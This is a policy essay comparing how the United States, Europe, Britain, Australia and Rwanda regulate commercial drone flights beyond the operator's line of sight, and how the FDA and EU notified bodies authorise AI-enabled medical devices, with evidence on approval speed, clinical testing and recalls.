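American law divides authority over drones by purpose. States and cities may not set altitudes, routes, equipment or pilot qualifications. They may control launch sites, apply their privacy and trespass laws to drone pilots, and decide how their own agencies use drones. More than a dozen states require the police to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance. According to Autonomy Global's *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline*, only a few federal bodies could legally disrupt or destroy a threatening drone until December 2025, when the SAFER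 SKIES Act extended that authority to states.

*Singer v. City of Newton*, a 2017 decision by a federal district court in Massachusetts, shows the limits of local authority over drones. Newton, a suburb of Boston, required owners to register drones with the city. It banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission, flights over city property without the city's permission, and all flights beyond the operator's sight. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone certificate, sued.

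The judge struck down all four provisions. The FAA had claimed registration for itself. The two permission requirements amounted to a ban on drones, because federal rules already kept small drones below 400 feet. The line-of-sight provision nearly copied the federal one but left out the FAA's power to grant waivers, so it forbade flights that the FAA might allow. The rest of the ordinance stood, and the judge told the city it could redraft the provisions.

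The judge also rejected Singer's broader claim that federal law left cities no role. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld Texas limits on low flights over prisons, stadiums and critical infrastructure. Its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the FAA's view that it alone regulates drone safety, since such limits affect where drones fly as well as what they photograph. Congress has not settled the matter. A bipartisan Senate bill of 2017, the Drone Federalism Act, would have let states and cities impose reasonable limits within 200 feet of the ground, but it never passed.

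### From the 2012 instruction to the 2026 deadline

The 2012 law gave the FAA until 30 September 2015 to integrate civil drones safely. The agency began with individual exemptions in 2014 and issued its small-drone rule, Part 107, in 2016. Anyone who passed a written test could then fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for business, generally below 400 feet, by day and within sight. Flying beyond sight required a waiver. The rule did not allow such waivers for carrying other people's goods for pay, so delivery companies had to become certified air carriers, like small airlines, and obtain exemptions from rules written for aircraft with pilots aboard.

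The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) defends this sequence as a "crawl-walk-run approach" that let the agency gather data from small operations without disrupting other traffic. In June 2021 the FAA asked a committee of industry and public representatives to advise on a general BVLOS rule. The committee reported in March 2022, but the FAA did not propose a rule for more than three years. Congress and the president set a series of deadlines.

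| Deadline | Set by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2015: integrate civil drones | Congress, 2012 | The 2016 rule covered flights within sight |
| 16 September 2024: propose a BVLOS rule | Congress, 2024 | The FAA proposed it on 7 August 2025 |
| 6 July 2025: propose a BVLOS rule | The president, June 2025 | The FAA proposed it on 7 August 2025 |
| 1 February 2026: issue the final rule | The president, June 2025 | The FAA reopened public comment four days before |
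| 7 December 2026: issue the final rule | Congress, 2024 | White House officials were still reviewing it on 3 December |

The FAA is the only regulator of drone flight, but other offices have to clear its rules. Michael Robbins, who leads the drone industry association AUVSI, told Congress that the draft proposal stayed at the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent body, until mid-November 2024. It then went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules for the White House. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the final rule reached that office on 10 July 2026. On 3 December, 146 days later, Ryan described it as still under review. Delays from successive reviews within one government add up much as they do between separate regulators.

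Officials say some of the delay was deliberate. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, said that the transportation secretary wanted a full discussion before committing the country to particular technologies, and did not want a rule that protected established companies. The long government shutdown of 2025 also added to the delay. At the same event, Keller Cliffton, the head of the drone delivery company Zipline, said that uncertainty about the rules was the quickest way to freeze private investment. Meachum's concern is reasonable, since a mistake in a nationwide rule would be slow to undo, but it doesn't explain the years between the committee's report and the proposal.

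### Flying by waiver

While the rule was pending, companies flew under individual waivers. In an early count by AUVSI, published by GPS World, only 51 of 3,946 waivers from the small-drone rule were for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), while 92% were for flying at night. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026).

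Counts of BVLOS waivers for the intervening years conflict. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 190 waivers, held by 134 operators, by October 2024. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* reports that AUVSI counted 203 in 2024 alone. The two bodies probably defined a waiver differently. On either count, the FAA seems to have issued most of its BVLOS waivers in the final two years.

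Waits also got shorter. The FAA aims to decide waiver requests within 90 days but doesn't guarantee it, according to its *Part 107 Waivers* page. Air carrier certificates for drone delivery used to take an average of two and a half years and now take six to eight months, in McNabb's account of the inspector general's audit. The number of certified drone carriers reached seven in 2025, which is still small.

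Permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS) often required visual observers, people posted on the ground to watch for other aircraft. This removed most of the permission's value, because a delivery company that must pay observers along every route saves little over using a van. In BEYOND, a federal trial programme that began in 2020, participants made more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, but only about 2% took place without an observer. The true share may be higher, because one operator told auditors that it had flown without observers when the FAA's data showed the opposite, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

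A national regulator should be good at learning from trials, and those errors are part of the agency's larger failure to do so. Two participants accounted for 95% of the BVLOS flights, the agency never combined the data from its various offices, and the auditors found that it was not using comprehensive data to inform its rules. The agency agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including a single searchable store of flight data.

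The permissions have nevertheless allowed large services. In August 2026, with no general rule in force, Amazon was extending drone delivery to nearly 500 cities (Gunn, 2026, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*). Companies still apply case by case for unusual operations. In November the FAA approved one company's long flight from Louisiana to a Shell oil platform (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approves Long-Range Drone Flight to Offshore Oil Platform*). Industry officials told Aviation Week's *Waypoint* that even the final rule would be only a starting point for commercial scale.

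### Who gives way

The hardest question in the proposed rule is which aircraft must yield when a drone meets a small plane or helicopter. Drones under the current small-drone rule must yield to every other aircraft. The proposal would partly reverse this, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position. Many aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that sends their GPS position, altitude and speed about once a second, and drones can carry receivers for it.

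Under the proposal, a drone flying beyond its operator's sight would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was broadcasting through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative, or was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. The crewed aircraft would also keep priority in the busy airspace around larger airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA counted about 3,100 responses to the original proposal in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened comments. More than half discussed the right of way.

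Pilots of crewed aircraft object that they cannot yield to drones they cannot see. A glider pilot at 300 feet has little chance of spotting a suitcase-sized drone in time to turn. Gliders and many ultralights have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter, and some other pilots do not want one because they fear authorities will use the signal to enforce noise rules. Pilots' groups told GAO it would be safest for drones to receive ADS-B signals and also have a second means of detection, such as a camera, a microphone or access to ground radar.

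Drone operators answered that the extra equipment makes a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous if it hits something. Researchers told GAO that the alternatives also have faults, because microphones pick up highway noise, cameras confuse aircraft with birds, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. Instead of the pilots' remedy, many commenters on the proposal wanted every crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry a transmitter. The FAA had considered requiring transmitters below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost to pilots.

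The FAA's compromise relied on a cheap portable beacon that any pilot could carry to keep the right of way. But in January 2026, more than five months after proposing the rule, the agency was still asking the public whether a suitable device existed and how soon one could reach the market. No manufacturer had taken up an earlier FAA standard for a simplified beacon. GAO also reported that the FAA had objected to the 2022 committee's version of the idea because some low-flying aircraft have no transmitter and some police and military aircraft legally turn theirs off. The proposal partly addresses this by exempting airports and dense cities, but a crop duster with no transmitter would still have to give way over a field.

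The pilots have the better argument until the beacon is on sale. Transportation Department officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, yet most BVLOS waivers rely on it. If the beacon becomes cheap and common, most of the dispute will disappear, leaving a disagreement about privacy.

The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, with the first capabilities working by about 2035. Drones cannot do this through ADS-B because the FAA generally bars them from transmitting on it, fearing that a million of them would swamp the frequencies. They need a different, two-way technology, and GAO's main finding was that the FAA had no specific actions or technical milestones for getting one. FAA officials said they had spent their limited resources on the BVLOS rule and on waivers. GAO interviewed only about two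 dozen organisations and warned that their views were not representative, but its finding about the FAA's planning rests on the agency's own plans. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to set roles, costs and milestones. When one agency has all the work, its urgent cases compete with its planning, and nobody else can do the planning.

### Other single regulators

The European Union has regulated drones by risk since 31 December 2020. A light drone that stays within sight and below 120 metres falls in the "open" category and needs no approval. Most flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) fall in the "specific" category, where the operator needs authorisation from a national aviation authority or, for a few standard scenarios, only has to submit a declaration. The riskiest operations, such as carrying passengers, fall in the "certified" category, where the rules are much like those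 for ordinary aviation.

For the middle category, applicants use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment:

1. They score the danger to people on the ground, from the drone's size and speed and the population below.
2. They score the chance of meeting crewed aircraft.
3. The two scores together give a level from I to VI.
4. The level determines how much evidence they must supply on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design.

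In the version that Europe adopted first, a drone up to a metre across, flying beyond sight over farmland in uncontrolled airspace, would typically reach level II. The same drone over a town would reach level IV. A parachute would lower the ground score, but the air traffic score would keep the flight at level IV. An applicant can work this out before contacting the regulator. American applicants had less information, as GAO had earlier found that the FAA had no guidance clearly explaining how it reviewed requests.

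The EU's arrangement is less centralized than the FAA's, because national authorities make the decisions under a single EU-wide regulation. Under this arrangement, the Irish company Manna has delivered food and medicine to suburban homes in Ireland, and by its own count it had made about 200,000 deliveries by 2025. Britain kept the same rules when it left the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority adopted a British version of the risk method in April 2025. But Britain's BVLOS services up to then were mostly trials, such as flights carrying blood samples between two London hospitals, and the government was aiming for routine flights by 2027.

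Australia issued its first drone regulations in 2002, earlier than almost any other country. In April 2019 its Civil Aviation Safety Authority approved a delivery service by Wing, a sister company of Google, in the northern suburbs of Canberra. The FAA certified Wing as an air carrier the same month, and Wing made its first American home deliveries that October in Christiansburg, Virginia. Wing grew faster in Australia. When it passed 100,000 deliveries worldwide in August 2021, at least half had been in Logan, a city near Brisbane. In September 2022 one of its drones came down on a power line there and cut electricity to about 2,000 customers.

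Rwanda moved earliest, signing an agreement with Zipline in February 2016, and Zipline began delivering blood that October. In 2018 Rwanda adopted performance-based rules for drones in general, which set the level of safety a mission must reach and let the operator show how it will do so. The United States at that time started from a list of prohibitions and asked operators to justify an exception to each.

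The Rwandan service has the best evidence of benefit. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 blood orders that Zipline delivered between March 2017 and December 2019. The average delivery took about 50 minutes, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road. Blood expiries fell by 67% after twelve months because hospitals could order blood when they needed it instead of keeping large stocks. The study could not show how many patients survived as a result of the service.

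Zipline's safety is harder to judge from outside. *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, an article by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that the company passed one million deliveries on four continents by April 2024. Zipline has reported no serious injuries. By the 3/n rule, zero serious injuries in a million deliveries is compatible with a true rate of up to three per million. Nobody seems to have published the matching figure for the motorcycles and trucks the drones replaced.

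| Place | Who approves a BVLOS flight | Early delivery service | Accidents and volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FAA | Wing, Virginia, 2019 | Over 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025; two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona in October 2025 |
| European Union | National authorities, under common rules | Manna, Ireland, from 2020 | About 200,000 deliveries by 2025, by Manna's count |
| Britain | Civil Aviation Authority | London hospital trial, 2024 | Mostly trials up to 2025 |
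| Australia | Civil Aviation Safety Authority | Wing, Canberra, 2019 | At least 50,000 deliveries by August 2021; power line accident in 2022 |
| Rwanda | Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority | Zipline, 2016 | 12,733 blood orders by drone, March 2017 to December 2019 |

These accidents caused damage and disruption but no known deaths. The kind of collision that worries pilots most has come from people who ignored the rules, and a slow approval process does not stop them. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone, flown without permission, out of sight and more than two miles away, struck an Army helicopter near Staten Island. The helicopter landed safely.

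### What sets the pace

All five places write their flight rules centrally, and four also centralize approval. Rwanda had a service running eight months after signing an agreement, while the United States took seven years to get from Congress's instruction to a first home delivery service. Centralization alone therefore doesn't determine how fast drones come into use. It may still affect the speed, but no country lets its provinces run their own air traffic rules, so there is no divided system to compare with these. Fifty American drone regulators might have been even slower.

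Changes within the FAA are more informative than differences between countries. Between 2019 and 2025, the agency kept the same exclusive powers but issued certificates about four times faster and increased BVLOS waivers from dozens to more than a thousand. This was partly due to experience on both sides, since later applicants could copy what had worked. Changes in priorities and staffing, including the use of AI to process waivers, also contributed.

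The legal default of requiring permission helps explain why American drones lagged behind American robotaxis. It explains much less about the differences between countries, because Europe, Britain, Australia and Rwanda also require permission for most drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight.

Traffic is a better explanation. GAO's *Federal Aviation Administration* (2025) puts American traffic at over 45,000 flights a day, in the busiest and most complex airspace in the world. Rwanda has a tiny fraction of that, so a drone there is much less likely to meet another aircraft. But crowded airspace probably makes safe operation harder rather than impossible. The FAA first let several companies fly commercial drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace in July 2024, in the suburbs of Dallas, near one of the world's busiest airports. The companies shared their flight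 plans through a common traffic management system.

Rwanda also had more to gain from drone deliveries. A hospital without the right blood can lose a patient in the time a truck takes to arrive, so a regulator weighing false approvals against false rejections should accept more risk for a blood delivery than for a takeaway meal. The Rwandan government was the customer as well as the regulator, so it would suffer from its own delays. That speeds up a decision, but it also gives the regulator a reason to overlook faults. The FAA, by contrast, had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in these years, and its officials would have had little to gain from a bold decision about drones.

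Statutory deadlines did less than Congress hoped. The FAA missed every one that had come due, although the president's order of June 2025 does seem to have prompted the release of the proposed rule, which appeared 62 days later after months in review. The law set no consequence for missing a deadline, so the FAA faced none when September 2024 passed, whereas British licensing authorities lose their veto if they ignore a robotaxi application for six weeks. Congress could have written a similar default into the drone law, for example by letting companies fly under the proposed rule until the FAA issued a final one. But that default would have given drones the right of way over gliders before glider pilots could buy a beacon.

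## Medical AI: one approving agency in the United States, many certifiers in Europe

Medical devices, unlike drones, allow a comparison between one regulator and several. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alone decides whether a device may go on sale. In the European Union, a maker applies to one of about 50 certifiers, called notified bodies, and a certificate from any of them lets it sell the device in all 27 member states. Companies have taken the same AI software through both systems for more than a decade.

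### The FDA's three routes

Most AI devices reach American hospitals through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If a new type of device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges the device on its own evidence and creates a category for it. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

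*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorisations of AI devices between 1995 and June 2026. The FDA granted 18 of them in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The review times in the table come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the 952 entries on the FDA's list in November 2024.

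| Route | AI authorisations to June 2026 | Median review time, entries to November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 134 days |
| De Novo | 40 | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 349 days |

Individual 510(k) reviews took from 7 to 722 days. The list counts each authorised version of a product separately, and Alshahrani estimates that it covers 1,195 distinct devices.

Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices, about eight per category. One careful review can therefore speed up several others, but a mistake in it can carry over to every device that uses the original device as its predicate.

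Makers may want to update medical software every few months, but a significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, American law has let makers agree changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass before release, and the risks. A company whose software finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds 90% of nodules. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make that change without a new submission. Anything outside the plan still needs one. NHTSA handles the same problem differently in its exemption for Zoox, amending the terms as the vehicle's abilities change.

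A change plan works best for software with one fixed task. Nobody can list in advance all the answers a chatbot might give. Zapotoczny and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any device built on a large language model. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for advice on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

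### How much evidence the authorisations rest on

Because 510(k) clearance depends on resemblance to an existing device, a maker can often get it without a trial on patients. Four studies have counted how many makers ran one, and their results differ mainly because they counted different things. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised up to 2023. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers 717 radiology devices up to June 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. The largest study is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026).

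| Study | Evidence counted | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | Some prospective data | 53 of 691 (8%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | Randomised trial | 6 of 691 (1%) |
| *FDA Approval* in radiology | Prospective testing | 33 of 717 (5%) |
| Ren and colleagues | Clinical performance study of any kind | 505 of 903 (56%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Registered trial | 34 of 1,357 (2.5%) |
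| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Trial measuring patient outcomes | 3 of 1,357 (0.2%) |

About half the devices have some kind of published clinical study, and between one in twenty and one in twelve reported testing on patients as they came in. These counts come from public summaries, and makers may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries mention. The shortage of testing on incoming patients is also less alarming than it looks for some software, because a test on stored scans with known diagnoses gives decent evidence that a program can spot bleeding in the brain, though very little about what doctors do when the program raises an alert or whether patients live longer as a result.

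Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that medical AI companies have little incentive to run clinical trials. Investors value a start-up for its FDA clearance, and a trial costs money, takes years and might produce unfavorable results. A company that runs one gains little advantage over a competitor that doesn't.

Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, typically about 15 months after authorisation. An American recall can be as mild as a software patch, so this isn't a count of dangerous products. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices whose makers reported no clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but most of that difference may have other causes. For example, devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. After the researchers adjusted for such features, devices with missing study information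 had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

### Europe: one law and competing certifiers

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect in May 2021, the maker first determines the device's risk class. In the lowest class, it generally certifies its own product. For higher classes, it hires a notified body, which audits the company's quality system and examines the technical file, including the clinical evidence. With a certificate, the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. National authorities designate and supervise the notified bodies in their own territory and investigate devices after sale.

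The European system comes close to the polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where one acceptance is enough. They suggested labelling applications that other reviewers had refused, and the 2017 regulation similarly requires makers to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. It also bars them from applying to more than one notified body at a time. The model doesn't include fees, but makers pay the notified bodies, so a body with a reputation for strictness may lose customers.

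European lawmakers considered a system closer to the American one after the PIP breast implant scandal. Citeline's *EU Parliament's Public Health Committee Debates Device Reform Proposal* describes a committee split over centralized authorization for high-risk devices. The final law kept the notified bodies and added expert panel scrutiny for some of the riskiest products.

It also produced a shortage of certifiers. Every notified body had to requalify under stricter criteria, and only about 20 had done so when the law took effect, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Many more products also needed a certificate, including most diagnostic software, which makers had often certified themselves. By October 2022 notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new law and issued about 2,000 certificates. An assessment typically took 13 to 18 months, while the median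 510(k) review of an AI device took less than five months.

In theory, a company facing a queue at one certifier can go to another, but that didn't help much here because nearly all of them were short of qualified staff at the same time. The cost of the new rules also weighed more heavily on small companies, which pay much the same as large ones to prepare a technical file. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, around 90% of them small or medium-sized.

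To keep older devices on the market, the EU extended their transition to the new rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class, according to the European Commission. The extension suits AI poorly because a device loses it if the maker significantly changes the design or intended purpose. A company may have to keep selling an old version of its software to avoid waiting for certification under the new rules.

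### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision, after an official evaluation found that the framework led to unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). The proposal would end the fixed five-year life of certificates, let makers agree on software changes in advance, much as the FDA does, and give the European Medicines Agency a larger role in coordinating national authorities. Competing notified bodies would still issue the certificates.

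A smaller reform, an implementing regulation of 4 May 2026, has already passed. It sets rules for notified bodies' quotations, timelines and recertifications, and is intended to make certification more predictable. The industry's association, MedTech Europe, welcomed it in *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026). But Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that the quotation and timeline rules do not cover contracts signed before 25 February 2027, and that notified bodies doubt they have the staff to comply. The FAA's record with drones suggests that deadlines do not solve a staff shortage.

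The larger proposal is still before Parliament. Its public health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies that earn fees from independent checks, warned that the result would be fewer such checks and new risks for patients. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament must then agree on a final text with the national governments.

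In the EU, AI medical devices also fall under the AI Act of 2024, which treats them as high-risk if they need a notified body's assessment. The maker must then meet requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight in addition to the device rules. One notified body can check both sets of rules in a single assessment, but only if it is qualified for both, and qualified bodies were already scarce.

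MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that Parliament wanted to resolve the overlap by folding the AI requirements into device law, giving makers one path to compliance, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep the two in parallel. The Council's approach prevailed in a May 2026 deal, which Parliament approved in June. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives the new compliance date for most AI devices as 2 August 2028. The arrangement could still change, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) points out, because the Commission's device proposal would make the device rules the main framework. A maker planning a product for 2029 therefore does not yet know which law will govern most of its paperwork. One central legislature wrote both laws, so centralized lawmaking didn't prevent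 the duplication.

### Britain: one regulator that relies on others

Britain has a single device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), but it does not approve most devices itself. Private approved bodies certify the riskier ones. British law still follows the older European rules, which let makers certify much of their own software and register it with the MHRA.

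Britain relies on foreign decisions for many of its other devices. Great Britain accepts devices with an EU certificate until mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on which generation of EU law covers them, and in 2025 the MHRA said it would consult on accepting them indefinitely. It has also been planning a shorter route for devices already authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia.

Britain's acceptance of EU certificates saves a small agency from repeating reviews and gets foreign products to patients sooner. It also means that any mistake in EU certification applies in Britain too. The two verdicts are perfectly correlated (r = 1), so the British regulator, the MHRA, catches nothing at the approval stage. It can still investigate and withdraw a device after sale, which is probably where a regulator with few reviewers adds most. Since 2024 it has also run a testing programme, the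 AI Airlock, in which it works with makers on questions that existing rules handle badly.

### Who approved first, and what happened afterwards

Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA and Europe*, searched government and private databases for AI devices approved between 2015 and 2020. They found 222 in the United States and 240 in Europe. Of the 124 devices approved in both places, 80 (65%) were approved in Europe first. The researchers suggested that less rigorous evaluation in Europe might be one reason. The dates alone can't confirm that, since a company's home market and its choice of where to apply first also affect which approval comes first.

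These counts are now out of date. The FDA's public list of AI devices has 1,614 entries, and Europe has no equivalent. The closest substitute is a count of radiology products. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found 173 with a CE mark in 2023, up from 100 in a 2020 survey. The share with any peer-reviewed evidence rose from 36% to 66%. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of approval dates under the new regulation.

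The main study of safety after approval is older and covers implants and other hardware. *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Of the 206 that also reached the American market, 129 (63%) reached Europe first, almost the same share as for AI.

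Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first or alone, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) that the United States approved first. After adjustment, the hazard of an alert or recall was 2.9 times as high for the European group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The comparison is imperfect because makers may send different kinds of product to Europe first, and some of the 103 devices that never reached the United States may have been the weakest.

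The result fits the polyarchy model, in which a system where any certifier can approve a device should approve devices sooner and make more false approvals. A lower standard of evidence in Europe would explain the result equally well. European law at the time required a manufacturer to show that a device was safe and performed as intended. For an implant that closes a hole in the heart, showing that it closed the hole could be enough to meet the performance requirement. American premarket approval required evidence that patients benefited, for example by having fewer strokes.

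Europe's lower standard looks like a better explanation for its earlier speed than competition between certifiers. Before 2021, makers certified much diagnostic software themselves, so competition could not have sped up its release. When the 2017 regulation raised the standard but kept competing certifiers, Europe's advantage shrank or vanished. In a 2022 industry survey, about half of companies said they were giving, or would give, the EU lower priority for the first approval of new devices. The comparison is imperfect because the number of certifiers fell when the standard rose, but that number has since recovered to about 50 and the complaints about delay have continued.

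Having several authorities may help more after approval than before it. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of problem reports and the safety notices that regulators in 18 European countries publish. Of the 77 devices with a problem in either source, 16 appeared in both, 36 only in the American source and 25 only in the European one. Seven of those 25 also had an American recall. Some of the gap must reflect devices sold in only one market, and some notices may have come after the recall. Even so, an American regulator that read only its own database would have missed about a third of the devices with known problems.

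### Two routes for medicines

The EU has also run a centralized and a decentralized system side by side for medicines, under the same law. On the centralized route, a company sends one application to the European Medicines Agency, a committee of national experts assesses it, and the Commission grants a single authorisation for the whole EU. On the decentralized route, the company chooses the countries where it wants to sell and asks one of them to lead the assessment. The others must accept the result unless they see a potential serious risk to public health. Disputes go to a group of national agencies and, if they cannot agree, to the central committee. Both routes allow 210 days for assessment, excluding time spent waiting for the company's answers.

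*An analysis of marketing authorisation applications via the mutual recognition and decentralised procedures in Europe* (Ebbers et al., 2015) examined 10,392 applications completed between 2006 and 2013, including those under an older procedure in which countries recognise an existing national authorisation. Only 377 (3.6%) led to a formal dispute, and 70 of those ended in refusal or withdrawal. On the centralized route, Regnstrom and colleagues (2010) found that 137 of 188 applications decided between 2004 and 2007 succeeded (73%).

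The 27% failure rate on the centralized route, compared with under 1% on the decentralized route, is only weak evidence that the centralized regulator is stricter. The centralized route is compulsory for biotechnology products and for new medicines for cancer and several other diseases, while the decentralized route handles mainly generic drugs. Companies may also withdraw a weak application before a formal dispute begins, and the 70 cases exclude those withdrawals.

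Within the decentralized route, disputes fell from 14.5% of applications in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. National agencies may have learned to assess evidence in the same way, or they may have stopped checking one another's work carefully. Less careful checking would matter a good deal for AI devices, but the dispute figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Centralized approval also does not bring a medicine to every country at once. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, reported in 2025 that patients waited an average of 578 days between central authorisation and availability, from 128 days in Germany to 840 in Portugal. National decisions about price and payment and companies' choices about where to launch first account for much of this variation. EFPIA has an interest in blaming national payers, but the European Medicines Agency can hardly have caused a 712-day gap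 between two countries with the same authorisation.

### Where the FDA's authority stops

The FDA regulates the products that makers sell, and the states regulate the practice of medicine. A doctor may use an authorised device for a purpose that the FDA never reviewed, and the state licensing board judges whether that use was competent. AI makes this division harder to apply, as it did the division between cars and drivers, because software that renews a prescription is both a product and something like a practitioner.

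Utah has let software act as the practitioner for some prescription renewals. A 2024 state law created an office that can relax rules for companies testing AI under agreed conditions, and in January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company. Patients with chronic conditions answer the software's questions, and it decides whether to renew their prescriptions and sends renewals to a pharmacy. The pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone.

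The company told the state that its system had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Those cases were not renewals, and agreement with a doctor doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The 250 reviewed cases are better evidence because they concern the task itself, but they are few. By the 3/n rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.2%, which would affect many patients in a statewide service. Other states can learn from the results only if Utah publishes the errors as well as the number of renewals.

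Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in August 2025 that bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law apparently makes no exception for products with FDA authorisation, which could become a false rejection if such products turn out to work. In a randomised trial of 210 adults that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, users of a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and because staff monitored the conversations, the trial provides little reassurance about unsupervised chatbots, the real worry that Illinois acted on.

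In January 2025, David Schweikert, an Arizona congressman, introduced a bill that would let AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Both would have to agree, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, and they would probably examine different things.

Whether an FDA decision displaces state law depends on how the device was authorised. Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this blocks many lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, because the FDA has reviewed the specific design. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let a suit over a 510(k) device go ahead, because the FDA had mainly checked that the device was equivalent to an older one. Only 21 of the 1,614 AI authorisations are premarket approvals,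 so for nearly all medical AI the federal decision works more like a minimum standard that state law can add to.

Some medical software reaches the market without FDA review. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support programs from the definition of a device. To be excluded, a program must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let a health professional check the basis of its recommendation. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some products that meet the definition. In January 2026 it widened that group to include programs that offer a doctor a single recommendation, where only one is clinically appropriate. General chatbots mostly fall outside the definition because it depends on the maker's intended use, and their makers say they are not for diagnosis.

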